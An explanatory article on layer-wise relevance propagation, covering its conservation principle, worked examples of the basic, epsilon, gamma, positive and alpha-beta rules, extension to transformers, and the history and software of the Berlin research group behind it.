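# Layer-wise relevance propagation: the Berlin method for explaining neural networks and its extension to transformers

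## What a relevance score is

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. It starts with the output value and works backwards through the layers, dividing the value among the neurons and finally the inputs that contributed to it. Each input's share is its relevance score. For an image, every pixel receives a score, and researchers usually display the scores as a coloured overlay called a relevance map or heatmap.

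One such map concerns a photograph in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection for testing object recognition. A classifier labelled the photograph "horse", correctly. The relevance map that Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, computed for this decision was brightest in the lower left corner, over a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection carry such a tag, and the classifier had learned to look for it. Its accuracy gave no hint of this. (The classifier was an older type of model, not a neural network. LRP works on both.)

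LRP belongs to explainable AI, the field that develops methods for making the decisions of machine-learning systems understandable to people. Samek and Müller (2019) give several motives for this work in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. A doctor, for example, may want to check a diagnosis before acting on it, and a scientist may want to learn which pattern in the data a model has picked up. Some methods in the field describe what a neuron has learned in general, but LRP explains one prediction at a time, and its scores apply only to that input. A network that recognises ships may rely on the wheelhouse in one picture and on the sails in the next.

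Bach, Binder and colleagues presented the method in July 2015 in the PLOS ONE paper *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The six authors worked mainly at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute, an applied research institute in Berlin, and at Technische Universität Berlin. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, credit Landecker and colleagues with an earlier propagation scheme for hierarchical networks.

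### Neurons, layers and gradients

A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron computes one number, its activation, from the activations of the layer before it. It multiplies each incoming activation $a_i$ by a weight $w_{ij}$, adds up the products together with a constant $b_j$ (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function $\rho$ to the result:

$$a_j = \rho\Big(\sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

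Training fixes the weights and biases, while the activations change with every input. A common choice for $\rho$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. A classifier's output layer has one neuron per class. Each neuron's raw score is called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. LRP usually explains a single logit, but it can also explain the difference between two logits, for example to show why the network scored "car" above "truck".

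The gradient of the output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes by a tiny amount. Backpropagation, also used to train networks, computes the gradients for all inputs in one backward pass. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives an attribution (a division of the output among the inputs) called gradient times input.

A network small enough to check by hand has two inputs, two ReLU neurons and no biases:

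$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\qquad f=h_1+3h_2$$

Take $x_1=3$ and $x_2=1$. The first neuron outputs 5. The second receives −2 and outputs 0, so $f=5$. As long as the inputs stay close to these values, the second neuron stays off and the network computes $2x_1-x_2$, with gradients 2 and −1. Gradient times input then gives 6 for the first input and −1 for the second, which add up to the output, 5. Montavon and colleagues point out that the scores add up to the output in every ReLU network without biases, because doubling all the inputs of such a network doubles its output. With biases, the sum may not equal the output.

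### The conservation equation

The question behind LRP is which parts of this input produced this output, and how much of it each part produced. If relevance is a share of the output, the shares have to account for all of it, and LRP demands this of every layer along the way:

$$f(x)=\dots=\sum_k R_k^{(l+1)}=\sum_j R_j^{(l)}=\dots=\sum_i R_i^{(1)}$$

The symbol $R_j^{(l)}$ denotes the relevance of neuron $j$ in layer $l$, where layer 1 is the input. The method requires total relevance to be conserved from layer to layer. Montavon and colleagues compare this to electric current, where whatever flows into a junction must flow out.

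In the small network, the output neuron starts with relevance 5. All of it came from the first hidden neuron, so the two hidden neurons get relevance 5 and 0. The first hidden neuron's 5 is the sum of 6 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$, so the inputs get relevance 6 and −1. The relevance in every layer sums to 5. Positive relevance marks evidence for what the network detected and negative relevance marks evidence against it, so the −1 means that $x_2$ lowered the output.

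A propagation rule is the formula that divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons feeding it, and conservation does not determine which rule to use. As a counterexample, Bach and colleagues considered dividing the output in proportion to the absolute size of each input's term. In the small network, the inputs would then receive about 4.3 and 0.7. These scores still add up to 5, but $x_2$, which lowered the output, now appears to support it. Bach and colleagues therefore defined LRP as a set of constraints that different algorithms may satisfy, and stated that a decomposition meeting the conservation equation is neither unique nor necessarily meaningful. Whether the individual scores can be trusted depends on the rule, and most of the later debate about LRP is about rules.

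### Sensitivity, removal and algorithm

People who ask why a network gave some output often mean a different question from the one above, and the two questions can have very different answers.

Sensitivity is how strongly the output reacts to a small change in an input, and the gradient measures it. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish it from contribution using two investments whose total value in ten years is $1.05\,x_1+10\,x_2$. The total is far more sensitive to the second, so any new money should go there. But if someone has already put 100 into the first and 5 into the second, the first contributes 105 to the total and the second 50. Montavon and colleagues write that sensitivity analysis of a car detector addresses "what makes this image more/less a car?", while relevance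 addresses "what makes this image a car?". A pixel can have a large gradient even when the feature it represents is absent from the image. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) uses this to argue for decomposition, on the grounds that a feature should count as relevant only if the image contains it and the classifier reacts to it.

The removal effect, or leave-one-out effect, is the drop in the output when one input is removed. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives it as $f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i})$, where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without feature $i$. In the small network, setting $x_1$ to zero turns off the first neuron but turns on the second, so the output falls only from 5 to 3.

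| Input | Value | Gradient | Relevance | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Sum | | | 5 | 1 |

You et al. note that relevance and removal effect coincide in a linear network. In other networks they can differ, and removal effects need not add up to any particular total. If a network multiplies its inputs 2, 3 and 4 to get 24, removing any one of them reduces the output by 24, so the three effects total 72.

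The removal effect has the advantage of depending only on the network's outputs, not on its internal structure. However, it needs a new run of the network for every feature, and someone has to decide what "removed" means, since a pixel cannot simply be absent. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of an image with grey squares and found that the size of the squares changed the result. Only the larger squares produced maps that centred on the main subject.

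Relevance scores do not describe the algorithm the network runs. The relevances 6 and −1 fully account for the output of 5, but they leave out the second hidden neuron, which was off for this input. A description of the algorithm would have to include that neuron, which adds three times the difference between $x_2$ and $x_1$ to the output when $x_2$ exceeds $x_1$. Montavon and colleagues made this distinction in 2017, when they sought a "functional understanding" of a model and left aside a "mechanistic or algorithmic understanding" of its inner workings.

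Mechanistic interpretability pursues the second goal. It tries to reverse-engineer the internal computations of neural networks, often by looking for circuits, small sets of components that together carry out one behaviour. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compare this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program, and hope that it will help to find safety problems in large models. The field is not sharply separate from LRP, because LRP's backward pass assigns a score to every neuron, including those deep inside the network.

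### The parts of a transformer

Widely used language models are transformers, and LRP needs extra rules to handle them. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of Llama, a family of openly available models that strongly influenced others such as Qwen and Mistral.

The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each, its embedding. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Neither block replaces the vector $h$ that it receives. It adds its result to it:

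$$h \leftarrow h + F(\mathrm{norm}(h))$$

The residual stream is the running total at each token's position. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because every later block can use what any earlier block has added.

The normalisation step, norm, rescales a vector to a standard length before a block uses it. The Llama version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its own length and multiplies it by a constant. The divisor therefore changes with the input, unlike a weight.

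An attention block contains several heads that run side by side. From each token's normalised vector a head computes three shorter vectors, using weights learned in training: a query, a key and a value. To update token $t$, the head compares the query of $t$ with the key of every token $s$ up to and including $t$. Softmax turns the results into attention weights $A_{ts}$, positive numbers that add up to one, and the head's output is the average of the values under these weights:

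$$A_{ts}=\mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t\cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right),\qquad o_t=\sum_{s\le t}A_{ts}\,v_s$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Queries and keys determine where a head takes information from, and values determine what information it takes.

The feed-forward block in current models has a gate. It computes two intermediate vectors from the same input, passes one of them through SiLU (a smooth relative of ReLU), multiplies the two entry by entry, and maps the product back to the size of the residual stream:

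$$F(h)=W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot W_{\text{up}}h\big)$$

After the last layer, the model normalises once more and computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The logit is a score for how well that token would continue the text.

An ordinary neuron multiplies activations by fixed weights and sums the results, so each input has its own term and there is a natural way to divide relevance among the inputs. A transformer also multiplies activations by one another: queries by keys, attention weights by values, and one half of a gated block by the other. When 2 times 3 gives 6 and both factors depend on the input, there is no obvious way to decide how much of the 6 to attribute to the 2.

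The textbook transformer is now a simplification. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, reviewed 59 documented model releases and found growing use of hybrids, which put different mechanisms at different depths. Some combine attention layers with recurrent layers that compress the preceding text into a fixed-size state. But the strongest open models still retrieve individual tokens directly.

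For a language model, a token's relevance is the sum of the relevances of the entries in its vector. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) state conservation as the rule that the token relevances in every layer add up to the logit of the predicted word. They add that the sum is exact only if every bias in the model is zero, because biases otherwise absorb some of the relevance. Setting the biases to zero and comparing each layer's total with the logit is therefore a quick way to find mistakes in an implementation. The paper also compares attribution methods on a task with a known answer, by explaining the difference between the logits of two verb forms and checking whether the relevance falls on the verb's subject.

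## How the Berlin group formed and grew

LRP came from a group led by Klaus-Robert Müller that had spent years on kernel methods, long the main alternative to neural networks. According to *Prof. Dr. Klaus-Robert Müller*, a profile by the DFG, Germany's main public research funder, he took a doctorate in computer science at Karlsruhe in 1992. From 1995 to 2008 he headed a research unit at GMD FIRST, a Berlin computing institute that became part of the Fraunhofer organisation in 2001. He has been a professor at TU Berlin since 2006. In the 1990s he and Vladimir Vapnik set out principles of the support vector machine, the best-known kernel method.

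A support vector machine classifies an input $x$ by comparing it with examples $x_n$ from its training data:

$$f(x)=\sum_n \alpha_n\,y_n\,k(x_n,x)+b$$

The kernel $k$ measures how similar two inputs are, $y_n$ is 1 or −1 depending on the example's class, and training determines $\alpha_n$ and $b$. Each $\alpha_n$ belongs to a training example, not to a pixel or word. With the simplest kernel, $k(x_n,x)=x_n\cdot x$, the sum reduces to one weight per input feature, so a user can read off each feature's contribution. Most other kernels give no such weights, so the user can't read off which pixels led to a decision.

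Müller and five co-authors, with Baehrens as first author, took up this problem in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2010). In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), Samek, Montavon and colleagues class its method with the early gradient-based techniques.

Alexander Binder and Wojciech Samek were working on image recognition at the time. In 2011 they entered an image-labelling contest with Müller and others, as a joint team from TU Berlin and Fraunhofer FIRST. Many image classifiers then used a "bag of words" method, which counted how often each of a fixed set of small visual patterns appeared in an image and passed the counts to a kernel machine. Bach and colleagues disclosed that Binder, Müller and Frederick Klauschen of the Charité hospital had applied for a patent on pixel-wise visualisation of bag-of-words features. This was the first patent application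 behind LRP. It did not deal with neural networks, but a second application, on relevance scores for neural networks, followed.

### The 2015 paper and its funders

The LRP paper covers bag-of-words classifiers first and then neural networks. PLOS ONE received it in May 2014 and published it in July 2015. Sebastian Bach, who has since published as Sebastian Lapuschkin, and Binder contributed equally.

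| Author | Institutions in 2015 | Funding named in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Sebastian Bach | Fraunhofer HHI, TU Berlin | PROSEC project |
| Alexander Binder | TU Berlin, Singapore University of Technology and Design | German economics ministry |
| Grégoire Montavon | TU Berlin | TU Berlin, as his employer |
| Frederick Klauschen | Charité hospital, Berlin | Human Frontier Science Program |
| Klaus-Robert Müller | TU Berlin, Korea University | German economics and research ministries, National Research Foundation of Korea |
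| Wojciech Samek | Fraunhofer HHI, TU Berlin | German research ministry |

Some of this money was for other projects. Samek's grant was for adaptive brain-computer interfaces, a topic close to his doctoral work on filtering electrical recordings of the brain (EEG). Müller's research-ministry grant was for the Berlin Big Data Center.

Bach and colleagues left two problems open at the end of the paper. They did not know whether theory could justify dividing relevance in proportion to weighted activations, and they had no settled way to judge a heatmap beyond looking at it. By 2017 the group had published on both, proposing deep Taylor decomposition for the first and a perturbation test for the second.

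### Two groups and a shared institute

Samek finished his doctorate at TU Berlin in 2014 and founded a machine-learning group at Fraunhofer HHI the same year, according to his conference speaker page, Applied Machine Learning Days' *Wojciech Samek*. HHI later made artificial intelligence a separate department with Samek as its head. BIFOLD described the aim as moving research on explaining and compressing neural networks into industry. Samek became a professor at TU Berlin on 1 May 2022. In an interview about the post, BIFOLD's *I want to move beyond purely 'Explaining' AI* (2022), he said he used explanations to improve models and make them more robust, and mentioned 12 patent registrations from his work with TU Berlin colleagues and others. He and Lapuschkin now head HHI's explainable AI group together.

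The Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD) connects the two groups. It grew out of two federally funded centres at TU Berlin: the Berlin Big Data Center, funded from 2014, and the Berlin Center for Machine Learning, headed by Müller and funded from 2018. BIFOLD was officially announced on 15 January 2020 (BIFOLD, 2020), although its website elsewhere gives 2019 as the year of the merger. Its two directors are Müller and Volker Markl, a specialist in data management. Its funding later became permanent, and the federal government and the state of Berlin together pay 22 million euros a year, according to TU Berlin's announcement of the opening ceremony. BIFOLD now has more than 150 employees and 14 research groups, which work on explanation among other subjects. The Charité is its institutional partner.

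In March 2026 Müller received the Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz Prize, Germany's most prestigious research award, worth 2.5 million euros. In *Fundamental research shaping modern AI* (2026), he told BIFOLD about two plans that are not about LRP. He would spend part of the prize on connecting his quantum chemistry models with laboratory experiments, and he also wants to combine tissue images with protein and radiological data.

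### Tutorials, workshops and books

The group began teaching the method soon after publishing it. Samek's web page, Fraunhofer HHI's *Wojciech Samek*, lists workshops in Barcelona and Taipei in 2016 and a tutorial at a signal-processing conference in New Orleans in March 2017. The group then gave a tutorial nearly every year at a large conference on computer vision, medical imaging or machine learning. It also showed LRP outside academia in 2017 and 2018 at CeBIT, then a large computer trade fair in Hannover.

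Samek and Müller (2017), *Tutorial on Interpretable Machine Learning*, is a set of slides from a half-day course. The speakers' reasons for explaining a model were to check it, learn from it, improve it and comply with legislation. One of their examples compared two text classifiers that were right on 80.19% and 80.10% of test documents. To see whether models with nearly the same accuracy also used the same strategy, Samek and Müller compared the words with the highest relevance in each.

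In December 2017 the group held a workshop titled "Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning – Now what?" at NIPS, the main machine-learning conference. The book *Explainable AI: Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning* followed in 2019 and includes an overview of LRP. Samek, Montavon and Müller edited it with Lars Kai Hansen and Andrea Vedaldi. Vedaldi had co-written the 2013 paper on saliency maps, which rank pixels by gradient and which the Berlin researchers regularly compared with LRP. A second volume, *xxAI – Beyond Explainable AI*, grew out of a 2020 workshop and appeared in 2022.

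### Software

Using LRP on a new model means replacing the backward pass with LRP's rules for each type of layer, so researchers needed new LRP code when they changed programming frameworks. The LRP Toolbox of 2016 supported Python and Caffe, the framework used for the large image classifier in the 2015 paper. Code for TensorFlow and for recurrent networks came later, and in 2019 Alber and colleagues published a Keras toolbox that offered several explanation methods through one interface.

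Zennit, first released in 2021, is the group's PyTorch library. Anders, Neumann and colleagues wrote it together with two companion programs, CoRelAy and ViRelAy, for analysing and viewing relevance maps across a whole dataset. The paper on all three appeared in PLOS ONE in 2026. According to its bibliography, Zennit draws on the LRP papers of 2015, 2017 and 2019 and on methods from other groups. For language models, Reduan Achtibat of the HHI group published LXT, short for "LRP eXplains Transformers", alongside AttnLRP, the transformer variant of 2024.

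### Fields that took it up

The researchers first applied LRP to data they already knew well. In 2016 Sturm, Lapuschkin, Samek and Müller applied it to networks that classify single EEG recordings. Fraunhofer HHI's *Interpretable Machine Learning* also lists papers from 2016 and 2017 on facial expressions, age and gender in photographs, and actions in video. Arras, Horn and colleagues applied LRP to text in *What is relevant in a text document?* (2017), using it to compare a bag-of-words support vector machine with a neural network.

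The group had been interested in pathology from the start, since Klauschen was at the Charité. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (2020), Hägele and colleagues trained networks on tissue images and computed relevance maps for the networks' decisions. Such maps are attractive in medicine partly because they can help catch models that rely on the wrong features. Samek and colleagues note that tissue images contain artefacts of preparation and labelling, and that a model trained on limited data may learn those instead of the disease.

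Other scientists had a different reason to use LRP. Many had stayed with linear models because they could see what such models do, even though these were often less accurate. Horst and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, presented LRP as a way to keep that transparency with a non-linear model, which they trained on recordings of how people walk. LRP was also used early in brain imaging, and by 2023 a review, *Recent Advances in Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, gave LRP its own subsection.

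Chemistry fits this pattern less well. Müller's group is well known for models that predict solutions of the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. Its recent models SO3LR, for quantum chemistry, and Atlas-2, for tissue images, are prediction systems, not applications of LRP. But the link between explanation and chemistry is older than LRP. In 2011, Hansen, Baehrens, Müller and others published a paper in *Molecular Informatics* on interpreting kernel models visually.

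Most of the papers above included authors from the Berlin group. They show that LRP could work on many kinds of data, but they are weaker evidence of how many people outside the group adopted it.

### Links to European rules

In 2017, Samek and Müller were thinking of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was due to apply from May 2018. Their slide put "right to explanation" in quotation marks. The phrase is common shorthand for the GDPR's provisions on automated decisions, and lawyers have disputed how much those provisions guarantee. BIFOLD's *Horses, airplanes, and the question of what explainable AI actually explains*, an article marking ten years of LRP, describes explanation methods as "embedded in legal frameworks", naming the GDPR and the transparency requirements of the EU AI Act. That overstates the connection, because neither law prescribes LRP or any other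 particular method.

Samek co-authored two reports on how to audit AI systems, which HHI published in 2021 and 2022 with Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and the association of its technical inspection companies. In 2025 he contributed to a paper on explanation for Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German expert network on AI. This work could influence how auditors and companies meet AI rules, but it did not make LRP a legal requirement.

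### The group's own three periods

BIFOLD's anniversary article divides the research into three periods. From 2012 to 2018, it focused on explaining individual predictions. From 2018 to 2023, it focused on what a model has learned, using tools such as concept relevance propagation, which assigns relevance to concepts inside the network. Since 2023, the aim has been to understand whole models. The main example is SemanticLens, a system for describing the role of every neuron.

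The first period fits the publications best, though in the article it begins with the rise of deep learning, three years before LRP. The article's description of LRP as the first systematic approach to explaining the decisions of neural networks is too strong. Bach and colleagues themselves cited two visualisation methods from 2013, and one of them, saliency maps, already scored the pixels of a single image.

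The boundary at 2018 is blurrier. Lapuschkin and co-authors compared the strategies of two whole classifiers as early as 2016. Samek's web page sorts his papers by subject, and none of the six under concept-level explanations dates from before 2023, when the second period was ending. Publication lags behind the research, and Samek was already lecturing on concept relevance propagation in 2022. Even so, much of his published work on whole models between 2018 and 2023 was about finding and removing spurious strategies. (The page covers only papers that Samek co-wrote, so it leaves out some of the work at TU Berlin.)

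The group never stopped working on explanations of single predictions. Samek's page lists eleven papers on explanation methods, seven of them from 2019 or later, including AttnLRP in 2024. A 2026 preprint by Zimmermann and colleagues, *Playing the network backward*, proposes another attribution framework, based on game theory. The periods are therefore a better guide to what the group considered new than to everything it worked on. Samek's lecture titles follow them closely, from "Concept-Level Explainable AI" in 2022 and 2023 to "Inspecting AI Like Engineers" in 2025. In 2026 he was lecturing on "The Science of Understanding AI: From Explanation to Control", and HHI researchers were publishing on circuits inside language models.

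## Propagating relevance backwards through a network

To explain a prediction with LRP, the user runs the input through the network and stores the activations of every layer. The user then chooses the output to explain, normally the logit of the predicted class. That neuron's starting relevance is its own value, and every other output neuron starts at zero. The backward pass applies a propagation rule layer by layer, starting at the output, and a neuron's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from the neurons it feeds. When the pass reaches the input, the user sums the scores that belong together, such as those of a pixel's three colour channels.

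Montavon (2016), in *Tutorial*, applies these steps to a photograph of a castle, using VGG-16, a widely used image classifier with 16 layers of weights. The highest logits were 11.0 for "castle" and 9.5 for "church". Montavon kept the "castle" logit and set the other 999 to zero. The relevance map highlighted the outline of the castle, while a traffic sign and a roof on the left got negative relevance. Users can also explain a class that the network did not choose. When the network is wrong, Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, suggest starting from the correct class to see which features supported it.

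### The basic rule

The basic rule of Bach and colleagues, now often called LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to what each neuron contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

The numerator $a_i w_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ added to the sum inside neuron $j$, and the denominator is that whole sum. The activation function does not appear in the formula, so relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged. The rule also works for activation functions that have no gradient.

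The small network used earlier had one neuron switched off, which hides most of the differences between rules. In the following network both neurons are on when $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)=3,\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-3x_2)=1,\qquad f=h_1+2h_2=5$$

The output of 5 consists of 3 from $h_1$ and 2 from $h_2$, so these are the two neurons' relevances. Neuron $h_1$ received 2 from $x_1$ and 1 from $x_2$, and its relevance of 3 splits the same way. Neuron $h_2$ received 4 from $x_1$ and −3 from $x_2$, which add up to 1, so its relevance of 2 splits into 8 for $x_1$ and −6 for $x_2$. In total, $x_1$ gets 10 and $x_2$ gets −5.

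These scores add up to 5, as conservation requires, but the score of $x_1$ is twice the output. The excess comes from $h_2$, where two large contributions nearly cancel and the rule passes both on at full size.

### Why the basic rule equals gradient times input

Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Interpretable Machine Learning*, prove that in a ReLU network without biases the basic rule gives exactly the same scores as gradient times input. The proof starts by writing each neuron's relevance as its activation times a factor, $R_j=a_jc_j$. If neuron $j$ is on, its activation equals the sum in the denominator of the rule, so the two cancel. If it is off, it has no relevance to pass on. This leaves

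$$R_i=a_i\sum_{j\ \text{on}} w_{ij}\,c_j,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c_i=\sum_{j\ \text{on}} w_{ij}\,c_j$$

The second equation is the chain rule that backpropagation uses to compute gradients in a ReLU network. At the output, relevance equals activation, so the factor is 1, which is also the gradient of the output with respect to itself. The factors therefore equal the gradients in every layer, and each input's relevance is its value times its gradient.

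In the example, the factors of $h_1$ and $h_2$ are 1 and 2. The factor of $x_1$ is $1\cdot1+2\cdot2=5$ and that of $x_2$ is $1\cdot1-3\cdot2=-5$. Multiplying these factors by the inputs 2 and 1 gives 10 and −5 again.

So applying the basic rule to every layer of such a network has no advantage over gradient times input and shares its weaknesses. The main weakness in deep networks is the shattered gradient, which can change almost as erratically as random noise between very similar inputs. Samek, Montavon and colleagues fed VGG-16 successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, and the gradient of the "barbell" output fluctuated much faster than the output itself. Relevance maps made with the basic rule are speckled as a result, and the other rules exist largely to prevent this.

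### The epsilon, gamma and positive rules

The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum $z_j=\sum_k a_kw_{kj}$:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

Bach and colleagues introduced the stabiliser $\varepsilon$ because a denominator close to zero can make scores arbitrarily large. With $\varepsilon=1$ in the lower layer of the example, the denominators rise from 3 to 4 and from 1 to 2, so neuron $h_1$ passes on three quarters of its relevance and $h_2$ passes on half. The inputs receive relevance scores of 5.5 and −2.25, and the stabiliser absorbs the remaining 1.75.

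The constant $\varepsilon$ absorbs the most relevance where a neuron's sum is small, because its inputs are weak or cancel each other out. This removes much of the noise from a map, but relevance is no longer exactly conserved. With a very large $\varepsilon$, no relevance would reach the input. The constant has to suit the size of the sums in a layer, so Montavon's tutorial sets it to a fraction of their root mean square. The tissue-image study *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used $\varepsilon=1$ in the final layer.

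The gamma rule reduces cancellation without absorbing relevance. It came with the overview chapter by Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, and it strengthens the positive weights, written $w^+=\max(0,w)$:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij}+\gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_k a_k\,(w_{kj}+\gamma w_{kj}^+)}\,R_j$$

With $\gamma=1$, positive weights count double. The split at $h_1$ stays the same because both of its contributions double. In $h_2$ the contributions become 8 and −3, which sum to 5, so its relevance of 2 splits into 3.2 and −1.2. In total, the inputs get 5.2 and −0.2.

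As $\gamma$ grows, the negative weights matter less and less, and the limit is the positive rule, also called the z-plus rule:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{a_i\,w_{ij}^+}{\sum_k a_k\,w_{kj}^+}\,R_j$$

Now $h_2$ gives all its relevance to $x_1$, and the inputs get 4 and 1. The rule has no constant to tune, and its maps contain no negative scores as long as the starting value is positive. But the map no longer shows that $x_2$ reduced $h_2$. Samek, Arras and colleagues argue that favoring positive contributions is practical because it is hard to work out each pixel's separate positive or negative effect in a deep network, so it is more useful to let a group of pixels share the relevance.

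The alpha-beta rule restores some negative evidence by dividing positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_i=\sum_j\left(\alpha\,\frac{(a_iw_{ij})^+}{\sum_k (a_kw_{kj})^+}-\beta\,\frac{(a_iw_{ij})^-}{\sum_k (a_kw_{kj})^-}\right)R_j,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1$$

The superscripts pick out the positive and the negative contributions. Setting $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ gives the positive rule. The other common choice is $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, which *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* recommends for its sharp maps. It turns the relevance of $h_2$ into 4 for $x_1$ and −2 for $x_2$. Neuron $h_1$ is a problem, however, because it has no negative contributions and the second fraction is zero divided by zero. If the software counts that fraction as zero, $h_1$ passes on 6 instead of 3. (Bach and colleagues wrote the rule with a plus sign and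 $\alpha+\beta=1$, so a $\beta$ of −1 in older papers is a $\beta$ of 1 here.)

| Rule in the lower layer | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon=1$ | 5.5 | −2.25 | 3.25 |
| Gamma, $\gamma=0.25$ | 7 | −2 | 5 |
| Gamma, $\gamma=1$ | 5.2 | −0.2 | 5 |
| Positive | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Removal effect | 4 | −5 | −1 |

The last row shows the effect of setting each input to zero. Without $x_1$, neuron $h_2$ switches off and the output falls from 5 to 1, so the effect of $x_1$ is 4. Without $x_2$, the output rises from 5 to 10, so the effect of $x_2$ is −5. The positive rule matches the first effect and the basic rule matches the second. None of the rules matches both, and no rule that conserves relevance could, because the two effects add up to −1 and relevance has to add up to 5.

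### Biases

A neuron's sum includes a bias that belongs to none of its inputs. LRP usually includes the bias in the denominator and assigns it a share of the relevance. If $z_j$ now stands for the sum including the bias $b_j$, the inputs of neuron $j$ together receive $R_j(1-b_j/z_j)$ under the basic rule.

If $h_1$ had a bias of 1, it would output 4 and the network would output 6. The inputs would still get 10 and −5, and the remaining 1 would go to the bias. With a bias of −1, the network would output 4 and the inputs would again get 10 and −5, which add up to 1 more than the output. The equivalence with gradient times input therefore still holds with biases if the denominator includes them.

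Bach and colleagues also allow the user to spread the bias's share over the neuron's inputs. In the first case this would give 10.5 and −4.5, which sum to 6 as they should. But an equal split also gives some of the relevance to an input with the value zero, even though it contributed nothing.

### Different rules at different depths

Early applications used one rule for the whole network, but researchers later began to vary the rule with depth, mostly because the maps looked better. They developed this practice for convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s. The lower layers of these networks slide small filters over the image, so each neuron responds to only a patch. A few fully connected layers at the top then combine the results, with every neuron taking input from the whole layer below.

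Montavon's tutorial uses this mixture for VGG-16:

| Part of the network | Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layers at the top | Basic | Stays close to the function, which is still simple here |
| Last two groups of convolutions | Epsilon, 0.25 times the root mean square | Removes weak and contradictory contributions |
| First three groups of convolutions | Gamma, 0.25 | Spreads relevance over whole features |
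| Pixels | Pixel rule | Handles negative input values |

The pixels need their own rule because the gamma and positive rules assume that activations are never negative. That holds after a ReLU, but VGG-16 receives pixel values that have been shifted and scaled, and some of them are below zero. The pixel rule, known as the $z^{\mathcal B}$-rule, uses the lowest and highest values $l_i$ and $h_i$ that a pixel can take. Its numerator, which the rule again divides by the sum over all inputs, is

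$$(x_i-l_i)\,w_{ij}^+ + (x_i-h_i)\,w_{ij}^-$$

where $w^-=\min(0,w)$. Neither term can be negative. If both inputs in the example can range from 0 to 3, the numerators for $h_2$ are 4 and 6, and the final scores are 2.8 and 2.2. Here $x_2$ gets credit for being only 1 when it could have been 3, which would have switched $h_2$ off. Empty areas of an image can earn relevance in a similar way. In the tutorial's map for a handwritten 3, two bars of background beside the digit are relevant, because ink there would have made it look like an 8.

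Another option for the lowest layers is the flat rule, which gives every input of a neuron the same share of its relevance and makes maps coarser. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) applied it to a picture of a cat and a dog. The map for "tiger cat" picked out the fur pattern when they used the rule in only the lowest three convolutional layers, but showed roughly where the cat was when they used it in all the convolutional layers.

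The same paper was the first to measure whether mixing rules helps. Kohlbrenner and colleagues used images in which people had drawn boxes around the objects, and calculated how much of the positive relevance fell inside the box. A score of 1 means the box contains as much relevance as it would if the relevance were spread evenly over the image. Their mixture used the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. The best version used $\alpha=2$ and the flat rule at the input.

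| Rules | CaffeNet, PASCAL VOC 2007 | VGG-16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Best mixture | 2.72 | 1.90 |
| Basic rule throughout | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| Positive rule throughout | 1.49 | 1.61 |

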